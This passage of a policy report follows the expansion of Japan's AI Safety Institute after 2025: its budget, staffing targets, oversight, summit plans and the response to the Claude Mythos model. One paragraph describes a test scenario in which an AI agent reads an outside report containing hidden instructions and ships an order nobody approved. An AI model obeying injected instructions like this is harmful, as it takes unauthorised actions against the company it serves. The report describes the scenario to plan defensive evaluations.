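Still, the party may have influenced the draft in private. *AIホワイトペーパー2.0* (2026), an overview of the LDP's latest AI white paper, lists the party's meetings since October 2025. The Cabinet Office presented an outline of the Basic Plan on 23 October. Murakami, J-AISI's director, and Cabinet Office officials met party members, apparently on 26 November, to discuss strengthening the institute. Some of the party's requests, such as more secondees, closely match what J-AISI wanted in January 2026, so Murakami may well have suggested them.

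Takaichi gave her order at the AI Strategic Headquarters, which she chairs and which includes every minister. She told Kimi Onoda, the minister for AI strategy, and Ryosei Akazawa, the METI minister, to bring in people from all ministries, industry and universities and build an institute of 200 people, on a par with Britain's. She can hardly have been responding to a paper that came out the same day. The party had also used Britain's institute as a benchmark, but had named no figure above 60. Four days later the cabinet adopted the Basic Plan, which, according to a later Cabinet Office summary, kept to roughly doubling the staff.

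The party's influence became easier to see in April 2026, when the Cabinet Office noted that some ministries had come forward to discuss secondments in response to the party's recommendation and similar calls. Ministries depend on the LDP for their bills and budgets, so they have more reason to listen to the party than to a small office inside IPA. As in 2023, the party seems to have backed a plan that officials were already making, but this time it added demands that could take staff and control away from the ministries.

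### What the 8.8 billion yen buys

The fiscal 2025 supplementary budget provided 8.8 billion yen (almost $59 million at 150 yen to the dollar) to strengthen J-AISI, about 23 times the 380 million yen of the year before.

The Cabinet Office's early 2026 response to the party, *自民党AI・WEB３小委員会提言等を踏まえた対応（AISIの機能強化、AIサミットについて）*, sets out the uses. J-AISI is to update its existing work, including its response to AI-driven cyberattacks. It is also to develop methods for testing AI systems, mainly for the safety of their Japanese-language output, and to supply these methods to companies. It is to write safety guidelines for AI agents and build tools for checking them. The National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology (AIST) is to research the safety of robots that work alongside people.

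The remaining item comes closest to the party's main goal. It funds a study of how to evaluate frontier models, AI agents and AI-controlled machines in advance, including steps towards a dedicated test environment. This prepares for testing models before release, but J-AISI would still need access to the models.

*AIセーフティ・インスティテュート 2026年度以降の活動の方向性について* (2026), Murakami's slides from March, gives an example of what J-AISI wants to test. A company uses an AI agent to plan production and ship goods. The agent reads an outside report that contains hidden instructions and ships an order nobody approved. A test therefore has to check what the agent does along the way, as well as whether it completes its task.

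Much of the money goes to outside organisations. Under METI's plan for one project, IPA hires companies to do the work. By March 2027 the project is to produce a guide and a testing tool for AI agents, three datasets, an evaluation program and a scheme for certifying AI systems. In METI's companion project on robots, some of the money goes through IPA to AIST, which works with universities and companies. J-AISI can therefore spend far more than before without employing many more people.

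The 8.8 billion yen would easily cover a larger staff for a year or two. If each employee cost 20 million yen a year, which is probably generous, 60 people would cost 1.2 billion yen, less than a seventh of the total. But the Diet provided this money once, for particular projects, and permanent staff need salaries every year. IPA can use project money to pay contractors or fixed-term staff. To create permanent posts, it needs income it can expect after the projects end, which is why the party asked for stable operating grants. On the same assumption, a staff of 200 would cost 4 billion yen a year. In its response, the Cabinet Office treated stable funding as a medium- to long-term task.

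### Sixty, one hundred or two hundred

On 7 April 2026 the Cabinet Office presented a draft roadmap for J-AISI to officials from across the government. It planned for 60 staff within about a year and 100 within about three.

| Date | Who set the target | Staff | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 December 2025 | Government, in the draft AI Basic Plan | About double the existing 30 | "Immediately" |
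| 19 December 2025 | LDP | 60 as a first step | As soon as possible |
| 19 December 2025 | Takaichi | 200 | None |
| 7 April 2026 | Cabinet Office, in the draft roadmap | 60, then 100 | Fiscal 2026, then fiscal 2028 |

The roadmap would expand J-AISI from the 31 people it had that April to 100, half of Takaichi's target of 200. It gives no date for reaching 200. After the first year, J-AISI would grow by about 20 people a year, and at that pace it would not reach 200 until fiscal 2033. According to the Cabinet Office, the British institute was aiming for 300, so 200 people may no longer match Britain by then.

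A slower plan may be more realistic. J-AISI had been short of AI specialists since its first year, and if it grew sixfold in a hurry, it might fill its posts with people who could not do the testing. One comment from the Cabinet Office's consultations was that J-AISI should set priorities based on its resources and timetable. But the Cabinet Office did not explain why it had stopped at 100.

Officials seconded from ministries were to make up part of the first increase. The Cabinet Office had been asking ministries for staff since mid-February, and in April it was negotiating the secondment of 13 officials. Five would work on safety guidelines for fields such as health care and finance, on data quality and on certification. Three would work on AI security and national security, and three on planning, accounts and personnel. One would handle relations with institutes abroad, and one would survey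 how people use AI.

With all 13 secondees, J-AISI would have 44 people and would still need to recruit 16 more to reach 60, even if nobody left. It was already trying to hire engineers, mainly researchers. The secondees were to arrive between April and July 2026 and stay for one or two years, so J-AISI would have to replace them before the end of fiscal 2028 to keep its numbers up. The Cabinet Office was approaching only the ministries it considered necessary, but the LDP wanted every ministry to take part.

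### Pay, oversight and the summit

The Cabinet Office listed higher pay among its short-term tasks. METI and IPA were to adjust IPA's salary system and rules so that J-AISI could offer high and flexible salaries. This is probably easier than changing civil servants' pay, because J-AISI's own employees work for IPA.

Making the Cabinet Office a joint overseer of IPA is harder because it requires a change in the law. The Cabinet Office had to send the supplementary money through METI, but as a joint overseer it could presumably fund the institute more directly. In April 2026, the Cabinet Office wanted to study both joint oversight and stable funding by the end of the spring. In July, J-AISI still listed only METI and the Digital Agency as IPA's overseers.

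The LDP had asked the government to consider hosting an AI summit. Takaichi went further and ordered ministries to work towards holding one as early as possible. The Cabinet Office compared 11 governments' in-person attendance at the first three AI summits and found that only Japan had never sent a minister.

Switzerland had already claimed the 2027 AI summit, so in early 2026 the Cabinet Office was aiming for Japan to host in 2028 or later. The LDP asked for fiscal 2028. By July, according to the Cabinet Office, the United Arab Emirates had announced that it would host in 2028. The office was still trying to arrange an early date for Japan. With one summit a year, Japan would have to wait until 2029 unless it co-hosted or another host withdrew.

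### How Claude Mythos changed the argument

In January 2026, METI argued for a stronger institute mainly on economic grounds. Security was already part of the wider argument, since Takaichi had included AI security in her order and the party had made countering cyberattacks one of its two goals. Security became much more urgent in April, when Anthropic's Claude Mythos model proved able to find large numbers of unknown vulnerabilities in major software by itself. Anthropic withheld the model from general release.

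In Adnkronos' May interview *Japan's Mythos Response "Must Involve Big Tech"*, Masaaki Taira, by then head of the LDP's cybersecurity headquarters, said a contest of AI against AI had come sooner than he expected. The party had drafted an emergency proposal in response to reports that the American government was discussing the threat with Anthropic and banks. Taira wanted to protect the financial industry first, with J-AISI and the National Cybersecurity Office supporting the financial regulator. He took a proposal to Takaichi on 14 May, and she told him she was already giving instructions for concrete measures, according to Jiji Press' *Responding to Mythos "Race Against Time"*.

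The government responded with a package called Project YATA-Shield. The health ministry's *対策パッケージ(Project YATA-Shield)及び関係機関への注意喚起* lists technical support from J-AISI among the measures, along with warnings to software vendors and closer cooperation with foreign governments and large technology companies. J-AISI thus began helping to defend critical systems while it was still recruiting staff.

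The Liberal Democratic Party's *AI White Paper 2.0* (2026), whose full text was published on 19 May, called J-AISI the "technical core of AI policy" and cited both Mythos and the spying operation that Anthropic had reported in November 2025. It repeated the party's December requests for a British benchmark, more secondments, flexible pay and secure funding. This suggests the party did not regard any of them as settled, though five months was a short time for most of them. The party gave no new staffing figure for J-AISI, but it wanted to at least double the secretariat of the AI Strategic Headquarters.

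The white paper also returns to legal powers. The party asked the Cabinet Office to consider penalties for companies that act in bad faith and ignore requests in government investigations under Article 16 of the AI law. It worried that in an emergency Japan would know less than the United States, Europe and China, where authorities have broader powers. It also wanted the Cabinet Office to keep examining whether operators of especially important AI systems should report on their safety arrangements, an idea from the 2024 draft law. Such powers could help J-AISI as much as extra staff, because its evaluators depend on what developers choose to show them.

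The government revised the AI Basic Plan after only six months. According to Jiji Press's *Japan to Enhance Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (2026), officials wrote the 19 June draft with models such as Mythos in mind. The cabinet approved the new version on 14 July.

The Cabinet Office's *Japan's Second Artificial Intelligence Basic Plan* (2026) gives J-AISI a larger role in national security. The institute is to evaluate powerful frontier models "proactively" to deter threats to national security, assess models' cybersecurity capabilities, and collect and share information about AI vulnerabilities and incidents. The government promised to recruit more technical experts, prepare a test environment and make sure ministries use J-AISI's results in their rules and guidelines. Mythos gave the government a stronger reason to expand the institute, but the plan's section on governance contains no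 staffing target, budget or deadline for J-AISI and does not mention joint oversight.

### J-AISI at the end of 2026

The latest known headcount is 31, from April 2026. In July the Cabinet Office said it planned to double the staff, so J-AISI had probably not reached 60 by then. Under the roadmap, it has until March 2027 to reach that number.

As of December 2026, it was unclear how many of the 13 secondees had arrived, whether IPA had changed its pay rules, and whether the government was preparing a bill on joint oversight. There were also no known figures for J-AISI in the fiscal 2027 budget request or in a new supplementary budget. The budget matters most because METI's project for guides, tools and benchmarks ends in March 2027, and without new money J-AISI could lose project funds just as it is supposed to reach 60 people.

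J-AISI's technical work continued. By July 2026, two of the three groups in its secretariat worked on evaluation research and safety verification. On 8 and 9 October it held its first joint technical workshop with the South Korean institute. About 30 people from the two countries took part, according to the news site Nihon Jiji Shimbun, and the Korean side presented its work on evaluating models and red teaming systems that handle more than text.

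There is no known case of J-AISI testing a frontier model before release. In March, Murakami wrote that it was still working towards being able to evaluate AI on its own, as the British institute does. On 3 June, Digital Minister Hisashi Matsumoto announced that the Japanese government had gained access to Claude Mythos Preview to strengthen Japan's cyber defences, according to PulseAugur's *Japan's government gains access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos AI*, a summary of a Japanese news report. This was about two months after the model became known. Whether J-AISI's own staff could use the model is unclear.

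The April plan calls for J-AISI, once it has its test environment, to check whether people could misuse new products from companies that have signed a memorandum with it. It would start with language models, then move on to AI agents and AI-controlled machines. Anthropic has signed a memorandum, but it has no known duty to provide a model before release.
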